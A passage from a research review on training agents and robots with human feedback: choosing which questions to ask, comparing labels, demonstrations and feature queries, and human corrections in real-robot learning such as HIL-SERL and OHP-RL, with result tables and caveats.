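| 0.90 | 0.47 bits | 0.22 bits |

The agent requests labels for the actions with the highest one-vs-all entropy. Erskine and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man, in Taxi (a grid in which the agent drives passengers to their destinations) and on four maps of Frozen Lake. They used a solved policy as the expert and corrupted its labels to imitate four teachers, with C = 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Each score is the area under the learning curve, averaged over 50 runs of 1,000 episodes, so faster learning gives a higher score.

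| Task | No feedback | Labels on random actions | Labels on the most uncertain actions | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 547 | 632 | 661 | 4.5% |
| Taxi | 201 | 209 | 210 | 0.3% |
| Frozen Lake, random map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 5.7% |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 0.8% |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 12% |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 38% |

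Having labels at all mattered more than choosing which questions to ask. In Pac-Man, labels from random questions added 85 points, and choosing the questions added another 29. On three of the Frozen Lake maps, the agent without feedback learned practically nothing.

In the last test, the agent had to control the blood glucose of simulated people with type 1 diabetes by choosing among six insulin doses. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of some preclinical trials. Five scripted teachers, with C between 0.3 and 0.9, gave feedback about 10 percent of the time. The table gives the share of time that glucose stayed within the target range during training, averaged over five runs.

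| Simulated patient | No feedback | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Choosing questions instead of asking them at random added 5 to 8 points, more than the spread between runs, although the test used only three of the simulator's 30 patients. The figures cover the whole of training, so they measure how quickly the agent learned, not how safe the finished controller was.

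Scripted teachers gave all the feedback in these experiments. Each had a fixed C, so it was as reliable on a close call as on an obvious blunder. A person would probably make more mistakes on close calls, which the entropy rule tends to select, so the rule's advantage over random selection could be smaller with human teachers.

### Asking only when progress stalls

An agent can also save effort by choosing when to ask. SPARQ, the method in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025), has the agent ask for help if its performance drops by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps. A scripted teacher responds by choosing the agent's next action. After each request, the agent must wait before asking again.

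SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The last column gives the total reward minus a penalty for each request.

| When the arm asked | Final success | Share of question budget used | Reward after charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random moments | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

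SPARQ needed half as many requests as constant asking, but random timing matched that saving and kept slightly more reward. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task is deliberately simple. Two coordinates describe the cube's position and the reward already reflects how close the arm is to it, so almost any moment is a good one for advice. They expect SPARQ to do better in more complicated tasks, but they tested only this one and have not yet studied how much the results vary between runs. They also report steadier learning with SPARQ than with random timing, and an even flow of requests might suit a human operator better than bursts.

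### Language models

Asking people fewer questions would be especially valuable in training language models. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

One study tested selection on real human judgements, using a stored collection of 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one to learn from, until it had 4,096. Depending on the method, it chose by how close the predicted preference was to 50/50, by how much the members of an ensemble disagreed, or by the preferences of one randomly chosen member. With a language model of 417 million parameters and five runs per method, none of these rules significantly beat random selection.

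To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on the full collection, so that they knew the exact probability of every answer and could measure the error in each prediction. Disagreement within the ensemble correlated only weakly with the size of the error (0.36 at best). They suspect that the ensemble members were too alike, because all of them started from the same pre-trained language model and initially differed only in a random final layer. Reward models for robots usually start from scratch and can differ more. Pre-training reduces the number of labels a model needs, but it may also remove the variety that selection depends on. The stored comparisons may also have been about equally informative, and Gleave and Irving acknowledge that selection might have helped more with newly written pairs of summaries.

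*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with newer models and another training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a language model's preferred answers more likely without fitting a separate reward model. The models had between about 2 and 7 billion parameters, and other AI models judged their answers. Compared with random choice, selecting questions did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model to its starting version, and each cycle of selecting and training took about 20 times as long.

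Choosing the questions did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, in training to avoid harmful answers. With random questions, the model's average accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, because training went badly wrong in some runs. With chosen questions, it rose by 0.1 points under the first judge and fell by 0.4 under the second.

The study tested only one selection rule, which was unusual. The rule picked the prompts with the most uncertain answers, then the pairs of answers that the model rated furthest apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the outcomes of those comparisons are the easiest to predict, whereas selecting for information gain favors outcomes that are hard to predict. The result is therefore evidence against this rule more than against selection in general. The extra time is computing time, which could be worthwhile if experts provided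 the labels instead of an AI judge.

Ji, He and Gu report a more favourable result in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024). They asked for a label only when the model's prediction was uncertain, and otherwise trained the model on that prediction. Their method matched a leading version of DPO with about half the labels. But they compared it with a method that used every label, so the result does not show that choosing which labels to collect mattered. A random half might have been enough too.

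The largest claimed saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, its method matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000. A larger model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the human labels. The researchers also project that a million labels would match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

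Unlike the ordinary method, Asghari and colleagues' method updates the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 prompts, so new questions always concern the language model's current answers. It also adds a small positive amount to each training signal, which prevents a collapse that affected earlier methods of this kind. Finally, it uses an estimate of its own uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. The tenfold saving comes from all these changes together. The right way to isolate the effect of selection is to compare the full method with their version that updates just as often but picks two of sixteen answers at random.

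Choosing questions by uncertainty can even do worse than choosing them at random. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) studies evaluation, where the aim is to find which of two models people prefer overall. Choosing the prompts with the least predictable preference consistently did worse than choosing at random, as did choosing the prompts on which the two models' answers had the least wording in common.

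### What the theorems promise

In theory, chosen questions can be far more efficient than random ones. Suppose a person has to rank 100 trajectories by comparing two at a time. A program that chooses each pair based on earlier answers, as a sorting algorithm does, needs roughly 100 × log₂ 100, or about 660 questions. Random questions would take about 25,600 on average, because only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours in the ranking, and all 99 neighbouring pairs would have to come up by chance among 4,950 possible pairs.

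*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says the efficient strategy requires answers that are immediate, reliable and transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Human answers are often unreliable. The example also exaggerates the disadvantage of random questions, because a reward model generalises from one pair to similar ones and rarely needs a perfect ranking.

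Ji and colleagues prove a bound for a setting closer to language models. The agent receives a series of prompts, offers two answers to each, and asks for a preference only if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it asks every time and the number of questions grows in step with the number of prompts. With a suitable positive threshold, the number of questions stays below a limit proportional to

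d² / Δ²

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best answer and a worse one. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The limit also quadruples whenever the gap halves, so it promises little when many answers are almost as good as the best.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee that adapts to the difficulty of the problem, and recommends asking about near-ties. The Bradley–Terry model supports this recommendation because the information one answer gives about the reward difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first option. This product is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.05 for a choice that is 95 percent certain. The two options still have to differ in their features,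 or the answer gives no information about the reward weights.

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, a system presented at ICML in 2026, does the reverse and includes two methods that favour pairs of answers with clear differences in quality. It is meant to produce training data for language models, and a pair with a clear difference can be a better training example even if it barely improves the reward estimate. The best question therefore depends on whether the answer will be used to estimate the reward or as a training example.

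*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves guarantees for agents that act over many steps and learn from comparisons of whole trajectories. The guarantees require a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds a good policy for any given reward. In practice, finding a policy is often slow and unstable, as Clarke found even in CartPole.

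A proof that chosen questions beat random ones must show that an agent asking at random needs more questions than a selective one, as the ranking example does. An upper limit on the number of questions the selective agent needs is not enough, because random questions might do just as well.

### When selection helps

Erskine and colleagues suggest that choosing questions helps most when a task has few acceptable solutions. If several actions are equally good, the agent may be very unsure which is best and use labels on a question that doesn't matter. The Frozen Lake maps partly support this, since the gain was largest on the maze-like map with narrow passages. But the random map, which had several routes to the goal, showed a larger gain than the easy map, which was more constrained. The maps also differed in difficulty for every agent, which could explain some of the differences in gain.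 The idea is still a conjecture with some evidence, and a cleaner test would keep the difficulty fixed and vary only the number of good routes.

Choosing questions should also help more when only a few can be asked, because random questions will eventually cover everything if there are enough of them. This argument is mostly theoretical. Clarke's CartPole result suggests that there can also be too few questions for selection to help, when the task is over before the agent can tell what it doesn't know. In *B-Pref*, the uncertainty rules led with both 1,000 and 2,000 questions. Asghari and colleagues even expect their advantage to grow with the number of labels, though their figure does not separate the effect of selection from that of frequent updating.

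The need for trustworthy uncertainty estimates has the most direct support. Clarke showed that selection can avoid useless duplicates when the estimates are adequate, and Gleave and Irving measured the estimates in a case where selection failed and found them weak. No experiment has yet taken a task where selection fails, improved only the uncertainty estimates, and found that selection then beats random choice.

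Most of these studies count answers, which measures only part of human effort. Questions that are hard for the agent may also take a person longer to answer. Participants in Tung and colleagues' study found CRED's questions easier than random ones, but CRED compares only trajectories that are optimal under some plausible reward. Rules that choose from trajectories the agent has already produced may lead to harder questions.

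## What kinds of question can people answer well?

Besides asking a person to choose between two trajectories, a robot can ask whether a motion was right, request a demonstration, or check whether some aspect of the task matters. Cakmak et al. (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, found that people considered a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions. But they sometimes ignored questions they thought were bad, so the form of a question matters as well as its content.

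### Labels, demonstrations and features

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish three types:

- In a label query, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was correct.
- In a demonstration query, it moves to a starting position and asks the person to show the task from there.
- In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the cup has to stay upright.

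The first experiment examined what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched videos of four unfamiliar tasks, questioned the experimenter, and then tried the tasks themselves. They asked roughly ten questions per task, of which 82 percent were about features, 14 percent were requests for a label, and 4 percent were requests for a demonstration. Being able to replay the videos at any time probably reduced their need for more demonstrations.

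In a second experiment, 18 people moved the arm of a humanoid robot called Simon to teach it to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two questions of the same type. At the end, the participants ranked the three types of question.

| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who found it the smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
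| People who found it the most informative | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| People who found it the easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Average time to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Average time to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant. People answered label queries fastest, but these queries took the longest to ask because Simon had to perform the whole motion first. The total time to ask and answer was about 17 seconds for a label or feature query and 31 seconds for a demonstration. Some people needed a feature query repeated; excluding them, the average answer took 4.1 seconds.

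The researchers paired each type of question with a single skill and wrote the questions in advance, so the differences may come partly from the skills or the wording. A robot that writes its own feature queries also has to make them understandable, which is hard when it represents the task by numbers such as the rotation of its hand around one axis. Simon dealt with this by holding the bottle at the angle it was asking about.

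Yes-or-no answers are easy to give but can leave out something important. One participant approved a way of pouring cereal, then wrote in the questionnaire that it would only work with a full box. The robot also can't tell from a "no" which part of the motion was wrong, so Cakmak and Thomaz suggest asking for an answer after each part. But a label query can uncover good behaviour that people wouldn't demonstrate. The robot, Simon, asked about pouring from a direction that no participant had shown, probably because its arm was hard to move there.

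### A demonstration first, then comparisons

A robot can also combine formats. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, start from the observation that a demonstration covers the whole task at once but often imprecisely, since robots are awkward to steer. A comparison is more accurate but gives the robot much less information. Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to set the starting belief about the reward weights w:

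P(w | demonstration) ∝ e^(β R(demonstration)) P(w)

Here R is the demonstration's total reward under the weights w, and β sets how much the robot trusts the demonstrator. Suppose two weightings are equally likely at first, and a demonstrated path around the laptop has a total reward of 6 under the first and 2 under the second. The demonstration raises the probability of the first weighting to 88 percent with β = 0.5, but only to 60 percent with β = 0.1. The robot then refines these probabilities using comparisons.

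The demonstration saves questions because the robot doesn't have to narrow down the possible rewards through comparisons alone, which give at most one bit of information each. For example, if a demonstration rules out all but 32 of 1,000 equally likely reward functions, five comparisons could be enough instead of ten.

In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the robot as much as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a Fetch robot arm. The demonstrations came from a program that knew the true reward, so a person's demonstration might replace fewer comparisons. Even with the program's demonstrations, starting with three worked less well than starting with one in the reaching task. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poorer demonstrations, which led the robot to assign more probability to the wrong reward weights.

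A robot that asked people to rank three trajectories learned about as fast as one that asked them to pick the best of five. This makes sense because three trajectories can be ranked in six ways, which is close to the five possible answers to the other question. Ranking also requires people to watch two fewer trajectories.

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm in two ways: with five demonstrations through a keyboard, and with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the second method produced the better robot and preferred to use it (p = 0.02 for both), but they did not rate it as easier. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, or about 11 minutes of waiting in total, and the robot chose its questions by volume removal, which tends to produce options that are hard to tell apart. No one trained the arm with comparisons alone, so the evidence that a demonstration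 reduces the number of questions needed comes from the simulations.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) argues that people should give demonstrations before answering questions, because a demonstration carries the same information whenever it is given, while a robot that has already seen one can choose better questions. The proof assumes that choosing the best question at each step also gives the best series of questions, which isn't always true. But in simulations of four tasks, putting the demonstration first was consistently, though only slightly, better.

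### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

Demonstrations can give the robot a misleading start. Suppose a teacher carries the coffee past the laptop several times, always keeping the cup upright but passing anywhere from 10 to 50 centimetres away. The demonstrations don't show whether the teacher is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. If the robot takes them at face value, it will treat the distance as unimportant.

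*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this variation to detect neglected features. Its program simulates demonstrators who do or don't attend to each feature, and records how much the feature varies in each case. Suppose a spread as wide as the teacher's occurs in 5 percent of simulations where the demonstrator attends to the laptop and 40 percent of those where the demonstrator doesn't. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the teacher neglected the laptop is 0.40 / 0.45, or 89 percent. The program compares every possible combination of neglected features in this way. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance from an apple.

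In this first version, published in May 2026, the robot named the neglected feature and asked for more demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed its current behaviour, or named the feature. Only naming the feature improved the learned reward on average. People who had watched the robot's current behaviour often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

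Much of the improvement came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. When it had named a feature, it learned mainly about that feature from them. Without this weighting toward the named feature, the same demonstrations made the learned reward worse. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were not significant. Naming a feature also did not significantly reduce people's workload, since they still had to push the arm through the motion.

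Merker and colleagues followed this with a method that asks for comparisons instead. It begins with the belief that the demonstrations produced, summarised as a bell curve, and changes it according to how well they taught each feature. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

| Feature | Weight according to the demonstrations | Weight in the corrected belief |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cup upright (taught well) | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
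| Distance from the person (neglected) | 0.1 ± 0.1 | Any value equally plausible |
| Distance from the apple (irrelevant) | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0 ± 0.1 |

Information gain then favours pairs that differ in the neglected feature.

The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. Suppose one path keeps the cup 50 centimetres from the person but tilts it slightly, and another keeps it upright but passes at 15 centimetres. Without guidance, someone might choose the second path because the cup stays upright, and the robot would have to work out which feature decided the answer. If the person focuses on distance and chooses the first path, the robot treats the answer as evidence about distance alone.

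Merker and colleagues tested the corrected belief in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features. The comparison method also started from the demonstrations and chose questions by information gain, as DemPref can, but did not correct its belief. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief outperformed the comparison method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one stove setting. Correcting only the irrelevant features produced a smaller improvement, so resetting the neglected ones also helps. But if the program wrongly flags a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot loses what it had learned about that feature.

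In simulations with one neglected feature, the robots that directed attention to it did best after a few questions, then got worse as they kept focusing on it. The answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others, and the method requires the squares of the weights to add up to no more than 1. If the weight for distance from the person grows to 0.9, no other weight can exceed 0.44, even if the weight for keeping the cup upright should be 0.7. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the neglected feature becomes clear, but they have not tested how people would respond to changing instructions.

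In the user study, 12 people each answered 80 comparisons on a screen, 20 in each of four conditions: with the corrected or uncorrected belief, and with or without the explanation. After ten questions per task, the corrected belief and the explanation had each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than their separate effects added together. The explanation also made questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and lowered workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

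A simulated teacher gave the original demonstrations instead of the participants, and the researchers told the robot which feature this teacher had neglected. The study therefore tested the questions, but not the detection step or whether people answer better about gaps in their own teaching. With participants, the explanation improved learning even without the corrected belief, but in the simulations, an explanation without the corrected belief eventually did worse than no explanation. Ten questions may have been too few for the harm to appear, or people may have kept the other goals in mind despite the instruction. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another liked balancing the features personally.

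Merker and colleagues also tested some of the learned behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, with a box standing in for a cat. When the demonstrations had been given without regard for the cat, the robot without the corrected belief still carried the knife closer to the cat after ten questions than the robot with it did. When they had been given without regard for the blade's direction, even random questions worked about as well as the new method, because blade direction already varied widely across the available trajectories.

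### Letting people name the criteria

In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot chooses what the person should focus on, from a list of features it already has. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets the person name the criteria instead. Suppose one robot picks up a slice of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast. It is hard to say which did better overall, but easy to say which was cleaner and which put the toast on the plate.

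The procedure has four steps:

1. An annotator watches two full attempts side by side, writes down criteria such as "speed" or "hygiene", and picks the better attempt on each. The program discards ties.
2. A reward model learns to score an attempt on any criterion written in words. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula for each criterion separately. Because it builds on a pretrained model of images and language, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as similar.
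3. The program scores every recorded attempt on a chosen set of criteria. The policy learns which actions go with which scores.
4. To use the robot, a person requests high scores, and the policy produces actions that fit them. The researchers can then collect new attempts and repeat the process.

For the toast task, the annotators made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, using 41 criteria. They made each judgement about 1.85 times as fast as a single overall preference, because one viewing produced several judgements. With five judgements per pair, however, each pair would take about 2.7 times as long as collecting one overall preference.

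The table shows success rates on four tasks with a real robot arm, based on 20 attempts per method on each task. The second method used only one overall preference per pair, so it used more pairs to collect a similar number of judgements, except for the shorts, where collecting that many would have taken too long. The third method imitated the original demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts.

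| Task | Several criteria | One overall preference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task favours the new method, because a single overall score doesn't indicate which of three bowls the robot should use. Without that task, the averages are 73, 39 and 40 percent, still a large gap. But annotators wrote their own criteria only for the toast task, and the researchers set the criteria for the other three. The results are therefore stronger evidence for judging several criteria separately than for letting people write their own.

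The advantage also varied in simulation. When the robot had to put two objects away in the right order, it succeeded 84 percent of the time with several criteria and 79 percent with overall preferences, a difference within the spread of the results. In another task, the demonstrations included fast placements on a left peg but only slow ones on a right peg. The researchers got fast placements on the right peg by requesting high scores for both speed and that peg, which overall preferences did not achieve.

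Separate criteria don't determine how much hygiene is worth compared with speed. Someone still has to choose which scores to request, and a robot may not be able to score highly on every criterion at once.

### Effort and information

The formats differ in what they demand of a person and in how much one answer can tell the robot.

| Format | What the person does | Most information from one answer | Main weakness |
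|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Judges one motion | 1 bit | "Wrong" does not identify the faulty part |
| Yes-or-no feature query | Says whether something matters | 1 bit, but about the whole task | The true answer may be "it depends" |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two trajectories | 1 bit | Combines all criteria in one choice |
| Ranking | Orders three trajectories | 2.6 bits | Takes more viewing |
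| Comparison on five criteria | Makes five choices about one pair | 5 bits | Leaves the balance between criteria open |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | No fixed limit | Needs skill and may neglect some features |

These are upper limits. Five judgements about the same pair will give less than 5 bits if, for example, the faster attempt is usually also the smoother one. In Palan and colleagues' simulations, one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons, so it would save time even if it took several times as long as a comparison.

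No study here had the same people use all these formats on the same task. The closest comparison of effort is between Merker and colleagues' first study, which used hand-guided demonstrations, and their second, which used comparisons with explanations. On a 100-point scale, people rated the physical demand at 31.7 for demonstrations and 3.8 for comparisons (p = 0.002). This difference is large enough to be convincing even with 12 people in each group, but the groups were separate, and the comparison group worked at a screen while the demonstration group moved a real arm.

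The studies are too small to show which format is less work overall or which one people prefer. Neither of Merker and colleagues' studies found a significant preference for explanations. In the first, five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference was not significant. If the true difference is that large, a study would need about 55 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

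## How are physical robots trained by human teachers?

Learning by trial and error is much slower on a physical robot than in simulation. In the larger Frogger game, each training run used to build Griffith and colleagues' automatic teacher lasted 50,000 episodes. At 30 seconds per episode, a real robot would need 17 days of nonstop operation to complete one such run, and someone would have to put the objects back in place each time. Random exploration is also risky because a bad action can damage the robot or whatever it is handling. The teacher also has to judge movements as they happen, whereas the Pac-Man game in Cederborg and colleagues' study paused after every move.

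### Five behaviours taught by remote control

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) applied TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted approval, to a wheeled robot called Nexi. The trainer carried an object around the room. Nexi's program received only the object's distance and direction, and chose between turning left, turning right, moving forward and staying still. The trainer gave feedback with a presentation remote, pressing one button for +1 and another for −1. A separate button stopped the robot to prevent collisions.

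Nexi moved slowly. A turn took 2.5 seconds and covered at most about 21 degrees, and a forward step took 1.5 seconds and moved the robot at most about 11 centimetres. The trainer taught five behaviours with the same program, changing only the feedback and the way he moved the object.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Minutes of active training | Minutes in the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
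| Go to | Drive up to the object and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Stop about two feet from the object | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn its back on the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is close in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind its back | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Nearly all the sessions that failed did so because what the trainer saw differed from what the program recorded. Nexi's visible movement lagged briefly whenever it changed action, so the trainer might press a button for a movement that the program had already counted as finished. Knox and colleagues made each action last long enough for the trainer to see it and respond.

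The more common problem was that the program kept using the object's last known position after the object left the range of the room's tracking cameras. If the trainer carried the object out of range on Nexi's left, walked round to the right, and praised a turn to the right, the program would learn that turning right is good when the object is on the left. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and the remaining four behaviours then succeeded in consecutive sessions.

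Those four also took much less time than the first, but the alarm was not the only change, as the trainer had practised for another half day and found a better teaching strategy. He was the paper's first author and the only person who trained the robot. The study therefore shows that button presses can teach a real robot simple behaviours, but not how well other people would teach it.

With only these buttons, a TAMER trainer can punish a harmful action only after the robot has started it. Knox and colleagues planned to let trainers judge an action before the robot started it. Later robotics research has relied more on letting the person take over.

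### How a correction becomes training data

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind called HIL-SERL, and *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025. It learns a task as follows:

1. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The program trains a classifier on them, which gives a reward of 1 when the camera images show success and 0 otherwise.
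2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and the program stores these recordings in a demonstration memory.
3. The robot attempts the task with its current policy.
4. If the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person takes over with a 3D mouse, and the person's actions replace the policy's.
5. The program stores the person's actions in the demonstration memory and in a second memory of everything the robot has done. It stores the robot's own actions only in the second.
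6. The learner draws half of every training batch from each memory, updates its Q-values and policy, and regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

Steps 3 to 6 run at the same time until the policy performs well enough. The learner can use both kinds of data because its algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. Like the Q-learning update, the algorithm needs only the state, action, reward and next state.

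Drawing half of each batch from the demonstration memory gives human actions extra weight. If that memory holds 5,000 steps and the other holds 50,000, a step in the first is ten times as likely to be drawn as a step in the second. But the robot doesn't have to copy its teacher. With a discount factor of 0.98, for instance, success after 50 steps is worth 0.36 and success after 100 steps is worth 0.13. Any quicker way the robot finds therefore gets a higher Q-value than the teacher's.

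The main alternative, HG-DAgger, collects corrections in the same way but trains the policy to imitate them, so the policy cannot improve on a clumsy correction.

Luo and colleagues found that a robot learned faster when its human operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the robot overestimate its Q-values. This probably happens because the robot learns to assign high values to the states before a takeover, even though it would have failed from those states on its own.

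### What corrections added in HIL-SERL

After training, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of the tasks below, though the true failure rate on any one task could still be as high as about 3 percent. The imitation results come from HG-DAgger, except in the last two rows, where the comparison policy simply copied 50 and 200 demonstrations.

| Task | Hours of training | Success with imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
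|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clipping the cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
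| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | not given | not given |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

In the first ten rows, HG-DAgger had as many training episodes as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of corrections. The amount of teaching was therefore about equal, and HIL-SERL had higher success rates because it practised for a reward instead of imitating. The Jenga task had no live corrections, because a person cannot usefully correct a whip in motion. The robot started from 30 demonstrations and learned the rest by practice.

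Luo and colleagues tested how much the corrections contributed by training the robot without them on three tasks. To compensate, they gave it 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30.

| What the person provided | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

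The robot succeeded at the dashboard task only with corrections, which also roughly doubled its success with the memory card, but it learned flipping without them. It never learned any of the three tasks without human data, presumably because random movement almost never reaches the only state that earns a reward. The table does not show whether corrections would be enough without demonstrations. The comparisons also don't test the effects of two other ingredients, a vision network already trained on a large collection of photographs and the reward classifier, which itself depends on examples that a person collected.

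Each policy learned one task from scratch in a setting with limited variation. The policies coped with some disturbances, such as someone forcing a gripper open, but the researchers did not test them in unstructured surroundings or on much longer tasks.

### Reading a takeover as a preference

HIL-SERL learns from the person's action but does not use the action the robot was about to take, which the person had just rejected. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores both and treats them as a preference for the person's action over the robot's. This preference concerns a single moment rather than a whole clip, and the person gives it without being asked.

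OHP-RL combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a second objective that moves the policy's action a towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. It minimises

β(s) × (distance from a to the person's action − distance from a to the rejected action)

The number β(s), between 0 and 1, sets how much the preference counts in state s. In states where nobody intervened, the program trains β towards 0. Where somebody did, it trains β towards

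1 / (1 + e^−(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's current action)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q-values in place of total rewards. If the person's action has a Q-value of 0.8 and the policy's has 0.3, the target is 0.62. The target falls to 0.5 once the policy's action is just as good. The task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the two Q-values should rarely differ by more than 1, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. The person's influence therefore weakens as the robot improves, but doesn't disappear in the states where the person intervened.

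One of the three test tasks was to press a bell from above with a Franka robot arm. Without the preference, the policy tended to make contact quickly and slid sideways near the button, risking a collision that could tip the bell over. The operator's takeovers therefore showed how to press the bell, which the success reward did not specify. The other tasks were to push a ball and to move a bag of sand, which changes shape as the arm lifts it. The table gives success rates after training, when the robot worked without human help.

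| Method | Use of interventions | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | As preferences, with a task reward | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SiLRI | Partly imitates them, with a task reward | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP (modified) | Changes the Q-values | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | As stored experience, with a task reward | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | Imitates them | 64% | 26% | 12% |
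| HACO | Changes the Q-values, without a task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |

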